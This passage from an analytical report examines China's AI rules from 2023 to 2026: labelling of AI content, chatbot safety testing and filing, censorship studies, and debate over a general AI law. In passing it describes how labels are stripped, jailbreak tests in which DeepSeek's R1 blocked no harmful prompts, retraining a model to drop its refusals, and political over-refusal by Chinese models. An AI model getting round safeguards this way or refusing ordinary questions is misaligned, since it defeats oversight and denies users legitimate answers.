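In the first three cases, the platform also writes its own name and a number into the metadata. Uploaders must declare AI content, and platforms must give them a button for doing so.

### One video from the tool to a repost

If a free user of Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video generator, makes a fake clip of a flooded street, the clip carries a visible mark in the picture and a hidden label in the file. OCPL found that paying users get clips without the visible mark, so the exemption in Article 9 has become a paid feature.

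The user then cuts the first few seconds in an editing program and exports the clip. The standard requires the visible label only at the start, so the cut may remove it. The export can also strip the metadata. Article 10 forbids *malicious* deletion of labels, which clearly covers a person who wants to cause a panic but perhaps not one who only wanted a shorter clip.

If the platform finds no hidden label on upload and the user declares nothing, labelling the clip depends on the platform's own detection, which may be unreliable. OCPL found that commercial detectors scored 91% on images made wholly by AI but only 55% on real images that AI had partly edited. The Measures set no minimum accuracy for detection. If the detector flags the clip, the platform adds a "suspected" notice and writes the value 3 into the file's metadata.

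AI labels can be lost when a viewer records the screen and posts the recording on a second platform. The recording may omit the first platform's notice, which appeared around the video and not in it, and the new file has none of the original metadata. The second platform then has to identify the content as AI-generated on its own, perhaps with a weaker detector. The standard includes an example of a digital signature that can expose tampering with a hidden label, but a signature doesn't help when the whole label is gone. A watermark would survive some of these steps, though heavy compression and deliberate attacks can destroy it.

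Content from abroad creates another gap. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, produces clips without a watermark by default, and OCPL notes that people in China can reach it through a virtual private network. China also uses a different metadata field from the one that Meta, Google and others use to identify AI images, which is described in *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* from IPTC, the news industry's standards body. A Chinese file that reaches one of their platforms may therefore carry its label in a field that the platform does not check.

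### Compliance since September 2025

Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) reports that Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and other AI generators labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, while leading social media platforms put notices on more than 220 million. Most of what a chatbot writes never reaches social media, so the difference is not in itself a sign of evasion. Calculating a compliance rate would also require an estimate of how much AI content went out unlabelled. The article cites researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, who said that in one investigation of cross-border fake news, the time needed to trace responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12. This is the best evidence that hidden labels help investigators, but it is a single case.

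The same article describes a market for tools that remove labels, with prices starting at 9.9 yuan. The Measures forbid anyone to offer such tools for malicious use, but reporters found them on major shopping sites.

The CAC disclosed its first major enforcement action under the Measures in February 2026 (Li, 2026, *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*). Platforms penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. In April the CAC turned to the companies that make the tools, summoning the operators of ByteDance's Jimeng, the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut) and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with virtual characters (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The sanctions included warnings and orders to correct the failures (Xinhua, 2026, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content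 labeling violations*). ByteDance is certainly able to add a text label to a video, so these failures, eight months after the rules took effect, were probably not technical.

Larger totals come from a wider campaign against AI misuse, which also covers impersonation, violent content and harm to minors. Its first phase, from April 2026, led to the removal of more than 6 million items, and its second to another 5.61 million by early September, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). The first phase of the previous year's campaign, before the Measures applied, removed about 960,000, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). The increase could reflect more violations or more policing, so it is weak evidence about labelling.

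In a spot check in early June 2026, OCPL still found many obviously AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat's video channels and on Rednote, a lifestyle platform. Rednote is one of the stricter companies. Between January and April it acted against more than 800,000 AI-run accounts, because automated users undermine the community its business depends on. Detectors also mistake human work for AI output, and some digital artists in China now livestream their drawing to prove that they did it themselves.

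Tests of Western platforms have been more systematic, and the results were poor. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos to five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, but even LinkedIn and Pinterest, the best of the five, missed some content from other tools. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* examined 354 automated TikTok accounts with more than 43,000 posts. The accounts left half of their AI content unlabelled, and the group estimated that TikTok itself labelled less than 1.38%. None of these tests covered a Chinese platform, so they can't show whether China's mandatory system works better than the largely voluntary one Western platforms used at the time.

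### Article 50 and the American states

The EU's counterpart is Article 50 of the AI Act, the bloc's general AI law. It has applied since 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for providers to make their output detectable. California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and covers generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. The three sets of rules put the burden in different places:

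| | China | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Metadata; watermark optional | Machine-readable, detectable mark on audio, images, video and text | Embedded disclosure in images, video and audio |
| Visible label | Wherever content might mislead | Deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest | Provider must offer it; the user decides |
| Platforms | Must check uploads and add notices | No duty | Duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027 |
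| Private individuals | Must declare AI content they post | Exempt | No duty |
| Maximum fine | None of its own | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation per day |

Article 50 places duties on both the provider of a system and the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses it. The provider must mark the output so that software can detect it, and the marking must be as robust as is technically feasible. The deployer must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video of people, places or events. Private individuals do not count as deployers, so someone who posts a fake video of a flood for fun does not have to label it. EBU Spotlight (2026) overstates the rule in saying that the EU requires labels on all AI-generated or modified content. Much of that content needs only the provider's hidden mark, and standard editing tools are exempt even from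 that. It is still unclear how much editing turns a photograph into AI content, and *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) treats the question as open.

The EU's rules are weakest on platforms. The Digital Services Act lists marking deepfakes as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks, but Article 50 of the AI Act does not require platforms to read a mark or show it to viewers. A European provider can therefore mark a video correctly without any viewer learning of the mark. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites a British parliamentary briefing from January 2026, which found that X had no specific labelling measures beyond the notes its users write.

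Western laws, however, require more than China's on detection. California requires each covered provider to offer the public a free tool that identifies content from its own system. In Europe, 82 companies have agreed to do the same under a voluntary code of practice. Early compliance was poor. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen large providers for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image from its own company's generator.

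A 2025 amendment will require large platforms in California to detect the embedded disclosures, show users what they contain, and stop removing them. This is close to the first of China's four steps, but California has no equivalent of China's duty to look for traces in files that have lost their labels.

Other states mostly regulate particular uses. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers since June 2026, and more than twenty states restrict deceptive political deepfakes or require labels on them. The First Amendment limits these laws too. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, including its requirement to label parody. A general duty on every user to declare AI content, like the one in China's Article 10, would therefore be hard to defend in an American court.

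## Public generative AI services and testing before release, 2023 to 2026

The Deep Synthesis Provisions already covered chatbots, but they dealt mostly with labels, users' identities and illegal content. They gave laboratories little guidance on training a model or showing that it was fit for release. The CAC published a draft of separate rules on 11 April 2023, and the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the generative AI measures), took effect on 15 August. These measures probably burden laboratories more than any of China's other AI rules, because in practice a company needs the CAC's approval before it opens a chatbot to the public.

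### From the April draft to the July text

When the draft came out, Chinese companies were hurrying to release rivals to ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority had just blocked ChatGPT over privacy, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) noted in its commentary on the draft. The Chinese draft went well beyond privacy. Its main duties were that AI output had to be accurate and respect intellectual property and privacy, and that developers had to submit a security assessment to regulators, according to AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents.

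Companies and lawyers made many of their objections public. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng used those statements to infer what the CAC was probably hearing before the comment period closed on 10 May. Han Kun listed the practical difficulties the draft would cause and suggested changes. On a strict reading, no large model could have complied with the draft. A language model predicts likely text, so no developer can promise that everything it writes is true, and nobody can vouch for the objectivity of the billions of web pages used to train it.

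Some of the pressure probably came from inside the government. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies signed the final text with it. They included the planning commission and the science ministry, which promote industry and research. The final text has much more than the draft about support for innovation, computing power and public training data.

| Point | April draft | July final text |
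|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in mainland China, with an express exemption for everyone else |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
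| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services with public-opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report; no deadline |
| Users' real identities | Provider must verify them | No duty in the measures |
| Fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own |

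Some of these changes eased companies' obligations less than they appear to in the table. Chatbot providers still have to verify users' identities under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and the narrower security assessment still applies to nearly every consumer chatbot because the CAC interprets the public-opinion test broadly.

The new exemption in Article 2 mattered more. It covers companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and let its own staff use it without a filing. It also needs no filing to launch a service solely for users abroad or in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, which Chinese law treats as outside the mainland. The rules do cover a foreign service that reaches mainland users, and Article 20 lets the CAC have it blocked.

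### What a provider owes

Under Articles 7 and 8, a provider must use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. If people label the data, the provider must give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work.

Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve official values that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. In practice, this bans much the same content as the Cybersecurity Law, from subversion and separatism to obscenity and harmful falsehoods. Article 4 also requires providers to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, choose data and refine models. This partly replaces the ban on biased user tags that the CAC dropped from the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions.

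A provider bears the responsibility of a content producer (Article 9), so it can't defend itself by saying that the model wrote the text. If it finds illegal output, it must stop, remove and report it, as under the Cybersecurity Law, and also retrain the model. If it finds a user using the service illegally, it must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the activity.

Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify the user, and they must answer requests to see, correct or delete personal data. They must also guard against minors' over-reliance on the service and run a complaints channel with published deadlines. Users can also complain directly to the authorities. Officials may inspect a provider and require it to explain where its training data came from, how large the dataset is and how the algorithm works.

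The measures leave most punishment to the cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws provide no penalty, agencies can warn the company and order a correction. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. A suspension would cost a chatbot company far more than the fine proposed in the draft.

### The test

The measures require a security assessment but do not specify what a service must do to pass. TC260 set out criteria in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document under which companies assess themselves and submit the report when they file. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. Its text is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and Pi and colleagues describe the standard as the de facto benchmark for filing.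 Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities, the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry.

Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups, and they set a minimum amount of test material for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | "Must refuse" questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
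| Violations of core socialist values | 8: subversion; harm to national security or image; separatism and instability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and obscenity; harmful falsehoods; other banned content | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9: ethnicity; belief; nationality; region; gender; age; occupation; health; other | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5: intellectual property; business ethics; trade secrets; unfair competition; other | None | 20 | None |
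| Violations of others' rights | 7: physical or mental health; likeness; reputation; honour; privacy; personal information; other | None | 20 | None |
| Failings in sensitive services such as medicine or finance | 2: gross inaccuracy; unhelpful answers | None | 20 | None |

The company builds four collections from this list: at least 10,000 keywords, at least 2,000 test questions, 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It updates the keywords weekly and the questions monthly. The questions that the model should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, so a company cannot pass by having its model refuse to talk about China.

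Suppose a company has built a Chinese-language text chatbot on 100 million documents. It would go through these steps under the 2025 standard:

1. Before collecting from a website, it checks a random sample. If 60 pages out of 1,000 contain illegal or "unhealthy" material, that is 6%, above the 5% limit, and the site is out. At 40 pages the company may collect the data, but it must then sample again before using it.
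2. It filters the whole dataset. Reviewers then read 4,000 documents and may find at most 160 bad ones, for a pass rate of 96%. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, here 10 million documents, and may flag at most 200,000, for a pass rate of 98%.
3. It puts 1,000 test questions to the model and has people judge the answers, then does the same with software as the judge. At least 90% must be free of all 31 risks, so each round allows up to 100 unsafe answers.
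4. It draws 300 questions from the "must refuse" set, and the model has to refuse at least 285 (95%).
5. It draws 300 from the "should answer" set, and the model may refuse at most 15 (5%).

The test allows a 10% failure rate in the model's raw output, before any other filter acts on it. The company must separately screen what users type, so bad answers should be less common in use than in the test.

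The averaging is a more serious weakness. In a minimum set of 2,000 questions, only 20 need to cover harm to a person's physical or mental health. A model that answered all 20 dangerously would lose about 10 points out of 1,000 and could still pass comfortably. Each political risk has at least 50 questions, but failing all 50 on one risk would lose a model only about 25 points. Companies also write their own questions, and the standard sets no minimum difficulty, so two companies with the same score may have taken very different tests.

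The figures for data sampling, answers and refusals have stayed the same since 2024, but other parts have changed. The 2024 document required companies to build only on a base model on file with the authorities, and it called for an assessment of the chip supply. Neither requirement is among the 2025 standard's rules for data, models and safety measures. The new standard adds checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and rules for models that run on a phone. Under the 2024 document, a company had to consider suspending a user after three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. Companies now set the number themselves and announce it.

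In its older document, TC260 also asked companies to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it included no test questions for these dangers, and they are not among the 31 risks.

The 2025 standard gives the 90% pass mark for answers in its main part, and the refusal rates and question-set sizes in an appendix of reference methods. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, is unsure how enforceable the stricter parts are in a market with fierce competition and rapid releases. Companies seeking approval still have good reason to meet the figures.

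### Filing a model and registering an app

Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment for public-opinion services and directs their providers to the filing procedure in the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, which gives them ten working days after launch to file. It does not require a company to wait for permission, but the CAC's practice is stricter. According to Pi and colleagues, a company filing a large model submits its service agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It then goes through rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office, which they say have no explicit legal basis. Baidu had offered its chatbot Ernie Bot only to invited users since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once it had approval.

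Beijing city officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time in the city to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). By then 216 models had completed filing there.

A company that only builds on someone else's filed model has to register its service, which is a lighter requirement than filing. For example, a travel agency would register a trip-planning assistant with its local CAC office if the assistant sends users' questions to a filed model through a programming interface (API). Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without approval of the substance. Once registered, the assistant must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. If the agency trained its own model and opened it to the public, it would have to file.

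By 31 October 2026, the date of the latest official totals, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings rose by two thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled. These lists are separate from the algorithm registry, but a chatbot provider normally appears in that registry too.

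The many approvals show that the regime has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing chatbots. The CAC does not publish refusals or withdrawn applications, so the pass rate is unknown. It also does not publish companies' scores.

### Unfiled services and the 2026 campaign

Pre-release testing matters only if the authorities act against services that skip it. The first targets of the CAC's 2026 campaign against AI misuse included unfiled and unregistered services, weak moderation, data poisoning and missing labels. According to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and with 26,000 accounts in the first phase, and took down nine open-source datasets. In the first phase of the 2025 campaign, officials dealt with about 3,500 products.

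The 14,000 include products with other faults, such as poor filters, as well as unfiled services. The total is still several times the 2,200 services and apps on the two official lists, which suggests that many small operators had ignored the rules or did not know about them. Huawei's app store now checks an app's filing and labelling before listing it, according to the same digest.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

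Outside researchers can't see the companies' test results, but they can question the finished models. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University asked nine models the same 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four of the models were Chinese (Baichuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (versions of GPT and Llama). DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and contain more factual errors.

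A model could pick up such habits from training on censored internet text. Pan and Xu tested this by asking questions in English as well as Chinese, since English training text contains much more criticism of the Chinese government. The Chinese models still refused more often than non-Chinese models when asked in English. This suggests that the companies adjusted their models deliberately, but it doesn't show how much was due to the CAC's test and how much to the companies' own caution.

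The 36% depends heavily on the choice of questions. In January 2025, Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on topics the company expected to be censored, and R1 refused about 85%. Neither figure describes ordinary use, in which few people ask about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Newer models may also behave differently from the older ones in Pan and Xu's study.

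Counting refusals misses part of the effect, because a model can also answer with the official line. The standard encourages this. A model that refuses too many ordinary questions about China's political system exceeds the 5% limit, and one that answers them critically risks falling below the 90% minimum, so the remaining option is to give answers the government would accept. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre is part of a government that competes with China in AI, but its finding is consistent with the incentive that the test creates.

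In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy statement, which the Merits & Tree digest summarises. Under the draft, a company may be deceiving consumers if it presents its AI as objective while suppressing or steering the output for reasons it does not disclose. A political filter that helps a chatbot pass testing in China could therefore create legal trouble for a company that sells the chatbot in the United States as neutral. The draft would not forbid political filters that a company discloses.

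### Content control, or a start on safety testing

The main evidence for calling the regime content control is in the standard's testing requirements. The standard sets its highest keyword minimum for the group of political risks, and the required refusal questions cover only that group and discrimination. A company must therefore test whether its chatbot refuses to promote separatism, but need not include any refusal questions about dangerous medical advice. The legal trigger also supports this view, since it depends on whether a service can influence public opinion.

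Defenders can reply that any such test makes a laboratory build what it would need for other safety work. It has to write and maintain test questions, retest the model after important updates, monitor it in use, and keep data labelers separate from those who review the labels. After that, adding questions about hacking or poisons takes little extra work. The CAC can also make the test stricter by changing the standard, which is quicker than passing a statute. There are some signs of a wider effect. According to Merits & Tree, the CAC credited MiniMax, a Shanghai laboratory, with spotting and blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek with screening its training data for anomalies. These are the regulator's reports on companies it supervises, and nobody outside has checked them.

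In an independent test in January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked DeepSeek's R1 with 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public test set, and R1 blocked none of them. In the same month, R1 refused most of Promptfoo's political questions. Models from outside China were also weak, and Meta's Llama 3.1, which had no government test to pass, failed to block 96% of the same attacks. But R1 shows that a company can train a model to refuse political questions without making it refuse much else. China's testing requirements have therefore not by themselves produced safety in other areas, and with the present thresholds they are better described as content control.

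### Outside the public-service limit

The exemption in Article 2 excludes a large share of AI use from the regime. In early 2025 many Chinese hospitals and local governments installed DeepSeek's models on their own servers. If only staff use such a system, it is not a service to the public, so the measures do not require an assessment, a filing or a complaints channel. The model may still influence a diagnosis or a welfare decision. The Personal Information Protection Law applies if the system processes personal data, but it does not require anyone to test the model's answers.

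Whether the measures cover tools for businesses is less clear. A company that sells contract-drafting software only to law firms is probably exempt, because its users are its clients' employees rather than the public. But the measures don't define "the public", and Pi and colleagues report that in practice the filing duty covers all public-facing services, including APIs open to users. A supplier whose API any registered developer can buy would be unwise to rely on the exemption. If a client puts the software into a public app, that client becomes a provider.

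The measures regulate services that generate content for the public, so a model run from downloaded weights may have no provider. A person who runs one on a home computer isn't using such a service. Publishing the weights is not clearly a service of this kind either, and the measures don't mention it. In practice, laboratories that publish weights usually run a public chatbot on the same model, so the model has often gone through the test anyway, and the downloaded copy behaves the same way. Retraining can change that behaviour. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions the original refused. The measures place no duty on anyone who retrains a model this way and offers no service in mainland China.

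The 2025 standard requires phone makers that build a model into their phones to keep a keyword filter on the device, update it whenever the phone is online, save safety logs and release fixes for security flaws. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven such services had completed filing, including those of Apple, Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, and three more followed in September and October. None of these requirements applies if the phone's owner downloads an open-weight model of the same size and runs it on the same phone, because there is then no provider.

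## The general AI law that has not been passed, 2023 to 2026

The CAC can close some of the gaps in the generative AI measures by writing further rules, but it cannot pass a general AI law. Only the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee can do that, usually on a bill from the State Council. The State Council announced in 2023 that it was preparing such a bill, but had not published a draft as of early December 2026.

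### How the bill lost its name

The State Council and the Standing Committee each publish a yearly list of the laws they are working on. Bills due for review that year come first, and projects still in preparation come after them. An entry's place is a fairly good guide to its prospects. In its plan for 2026, the Standing Committee put a law against cross-border corruption among nineteen bills due for a first reading, and it passed that law on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). AI has never stood that high:

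| Plan | Entry on AI |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | A draft AI law, among bills in preparation |
| State Council, 2024 | The same |
| State Council, 2025 | No AI bill; a general line on legislation for AI's "healthy development" |
| Standing Committee, 2026 | Legislation on AI's "healthy development", among projects in preparation |
| State Council, 2026 | Faster "comprehensive legislation" on AI's healthy development |

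For 2025, the State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) lists 16 bills due for submission and 25 in preparation, including a telecoms law and a revised law on blood donation, but nothing on AI. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law had not moved up in priority. If anything, it had moved down, since what had been a named bill was now only a topic, which could lead to one law, several laws or none.

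The State Council used firmer language in May 2026 and, according to Legal Daily, also promised faster legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious, putting AI in the last clause of its preparatory list, beside taxation, farm support and online abuse. Officials are to research and draft these projects, and the committee will review them if circumstances allow. In March, committee member Xu Anbiao told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a worldwide problem because lawmakers have to balance regulation against support.

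In October 2025, the Party's Central Committee asked for better AI laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, without naming a general law, in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Caixin, a business news outlet, reported that Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said at a press conference about the plan on 3 November 2026 that the government would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation as the main framework of the legal system for AI.

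Officials have given no date for the law. *PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft* (Cowhig, 2026) expects lawmakers to discuss a draft in 2027 but cites no official source. The Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times before voting, so a bill introduced early in 2027 might not pass until the end of that year or later.

### What the scholars propose

Three groups of law professors had published their own drafts of a general AI law by April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The drafts are unofficial, though some of the professors who wrote them advise the government.

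| | Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) | Nanjing University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead author | Zhou Hui | Zhang Linghan | Chen Kun |
| Released | August 2023; version 3.0 in March 2025 | March 2024 | April 2026 |
| Length | About 30 pages | About 30 pages | 13 pages |
| Strictest treatment | Licences for high-risk uses | Extra duties for "critical AI" | Bans on some uses; a high-risk tier |

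The CASS model law would require a licence for products and services on a "negative list" of high-risk uses, and only a filing for the rest. According to AI Safety in China, version 3.0 added a provision letting developers of open-source models train on copyrighted online material unless its creators opted out (Article 21). The new version would also require companies to set up internal channels for whistleblowers, and bar them from retaliating against an employee who reported, for example, that the company had distorted its security assessment (Article 70). That clause would be useful under the present system, in which companies write their own test questions for chatbots.

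In the CUPL draft, "critical AI" includes systems in critical infrastructure, systems with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a threshold of computing power, size or use. A model's scale could therefore trigger duties, whereas the existing rules on algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots depend mainly on what a service does and whom it reaches.

Nanjing's "basic law" leaves most details to later regulations. Its tiers resemble those of the EU's AI Act, which gives far more detail on what each tier entails. Article 25 of the Nanjing text bans uses that harm national security, support terrorism, seriously violate human dignity or manipulate minors. It also bans large-scale unlawful discrimination and surveillance, so a police surveillance programme with legal authority would escape the ban.

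Article 26 defines the high-risk tier, which covers four kinds of activity:

- those that affect life, safety or major property;
- those that affect fundamental rights or major public interests;
- uses in critical infrastructure, courts, administrative enforcement, education, employment, finance or healthcare;
- systems that may cause systemic risk because they can spread content widely, make automated decisions, synthesise media, mobilise people or spread across borders.

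This tier would cover several systems that the generative AI measures miss. A hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own servers for its doctors would be carrying out a high-risk activity, and so would a bank that uses a program to decide on loans. The state would also face limits on its own use of AI (Articles 48 to 51), whereas the three data and security statutes leave the discipline of government bodies to their superiors. It is less clear whether the tier would cover a powerful model that a laboratory uses only internally, since Article 26 deals mostly with uses and effects.

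Chen had earlier argued for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector. The weakness of this design is that, until the other three laws or detailed regulations exist, many duties in the basic law could carry no fine, like the duty in Article 28 of the Data Security Law.

A fourth group, at Zhejiang University, published version 1.0 of its draft in October 2026. *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) quotes scholars who told Caixin that the draft protects users' rights and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many steps before launch and the burden on small firms. Version 2.0 followed on 7 November, with rules for AI agents. According to a news report translated by Cowhig, users would have to be able to set an agent's purpose, its powers, how long those powers last and whether it may delegate. An agent could not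 widen its own authority by reinterpreting the task. Li Wenlong, one of the drafters, gave the example that an agent asked to compare prices at two restaurants could not then place an order.

Cowhig also mentions a version 4.0 of the CASS model law and a version 1.1 of the Nanjing draft. Both mentions come from a chatbot's answer, so the existence of these versions still needs checking.

### Whether to legislate now

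In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic statute was "not advisable". According to AI Safety in China, they argued that a statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. He Bo, who heads the internet law centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, made a different argument in an interview with 袁 and 赵 (2026), *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发，专访中国信通院何波*. He said that the basic legal framework already exists and the main task is to enforce it. The CAC's 2026 campaign gives this view some support, since many of the AI products it dealt with had apparently ignored rules already in force.

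Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, defended the step-by-step approach to Legal Daily in July. Zhi argued that AI has so many uses that a law covering all of them risks being reduced to empty principles. Rules for single fields are more precise, in Zhi's view, and the national legislature can learn from court cases and local legislation. But Zhi also wanted to raise algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessments to a higher legal rank within three to five years, and to divide liability clearly among developers, providers and users. A general AI law would do much the same, so Zhi and supporters of such a law disagree mostly about timing.

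Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of the CASS and CUPL proposals, argued in *Science* in 2025 for simplifying and harmonising the existing rules, possibly in one AI law. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the article described the exemptions for research and open-source models as good for innovation but called for more caution about the most advanced models. The co-authors included staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek, who had an obvious interest in simpler rules. But the existing rules do overlap, since one public chatbot may have to go through several filings under rules signed by different combinations of agencies.

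The low rank of the existing rules is a stronger argument for a general law. Departmental rules can set only limited fines, and the Administrative Licensing Law bars them from creating new licences, which leaves the legal basis for the CAC's approval of chatbots before release uncertain. A statute could give that practice a proper legal basis and give companies firmer grounds for challenging a refusal. Only national legislation can set the basic rules of civil liability. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes in September 2026, but judges can only apply and interpret existing law.

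The objection about rigidity is therefore strongest against a law that fixes technical details. Legislators could put powers, penalties and liability in the statute and leave test scores to standards, much as the generative AI measures leave the 90% pass mark to TC260. Some gaps could be closed without a statute. The health and internet regulators could probably issue a departmental rule requiring hospitals to test their in-house chatbots, though the fines would be small. A law that officials describe in terms of "healthy development" may also promote AI more than it restrains it. Zhi, for example, wants the law to prioritize innovation.

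### What the Cybersecurity Law amendment changed

Instead of a separate AI law, the Standing Committee passed an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The amendment added Article 20, the law's first provision on AI. Among Chinese legal scholars, Zhi calls it a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI, and Zou Xuegeng of CUPL, in an article translated in Cowhig's *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees it as further legal support for AI governance. AI Safety in China, however, found no new binding obligations for developers.

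The wording of the article shows that the newsletter is right. Under it, the state supports basic research, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". Under the second paragraph, the state encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article is in the chapter on support and promotion, gives companies no instructions and carries no fine. Zou and Zhi are right that regulators can cite it when they write new rules, but by itself it puts no duty on any developer, provider or user.

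The new fines matter more to AI companies. They apply when an operator fails in its duty to stop, delete and record prohibited content:

| Situation | Until the end of 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach | Warning and order to correct | The same, with an optional fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Refusal to correct, or a serious case | 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | 500,000 to 2 million yuan |
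| Especially serious consequences | No separate tier | 2 million to 10 million yuan |

Managers can be fined up to 1 million yuan. The top fine for failing to protect a network also rose to 10 million yuan, which applies when critical infrastructure loses its main functions.

The new scale of fines also covers chatbots through the generative AI measures. A provider that fails to act on banned output can now be fined a hundred times the usual maximum for a departmental rule. But these fines do not apply if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that is not otherwise illegal content. The amendment raised penalties where the regime was already strict and left the rules for other systems unchanged.

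### Ethics review before a project begins

The ethics rules apply earlier in development. On 2 April 2026 the MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures on AI ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they go ahead. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but AI Safety in China notes that the final text drops those words (Article 9). An institution can have an outside service centre do its reviews. The duty also has a basis in statute, because the Science and Technology Progress Law already requires these bodies to review the ethics of their research.

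Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The August 2025 draft, which the final measures largely follow, took its list from general ethics rules of 2023. It named the development of:

1. systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
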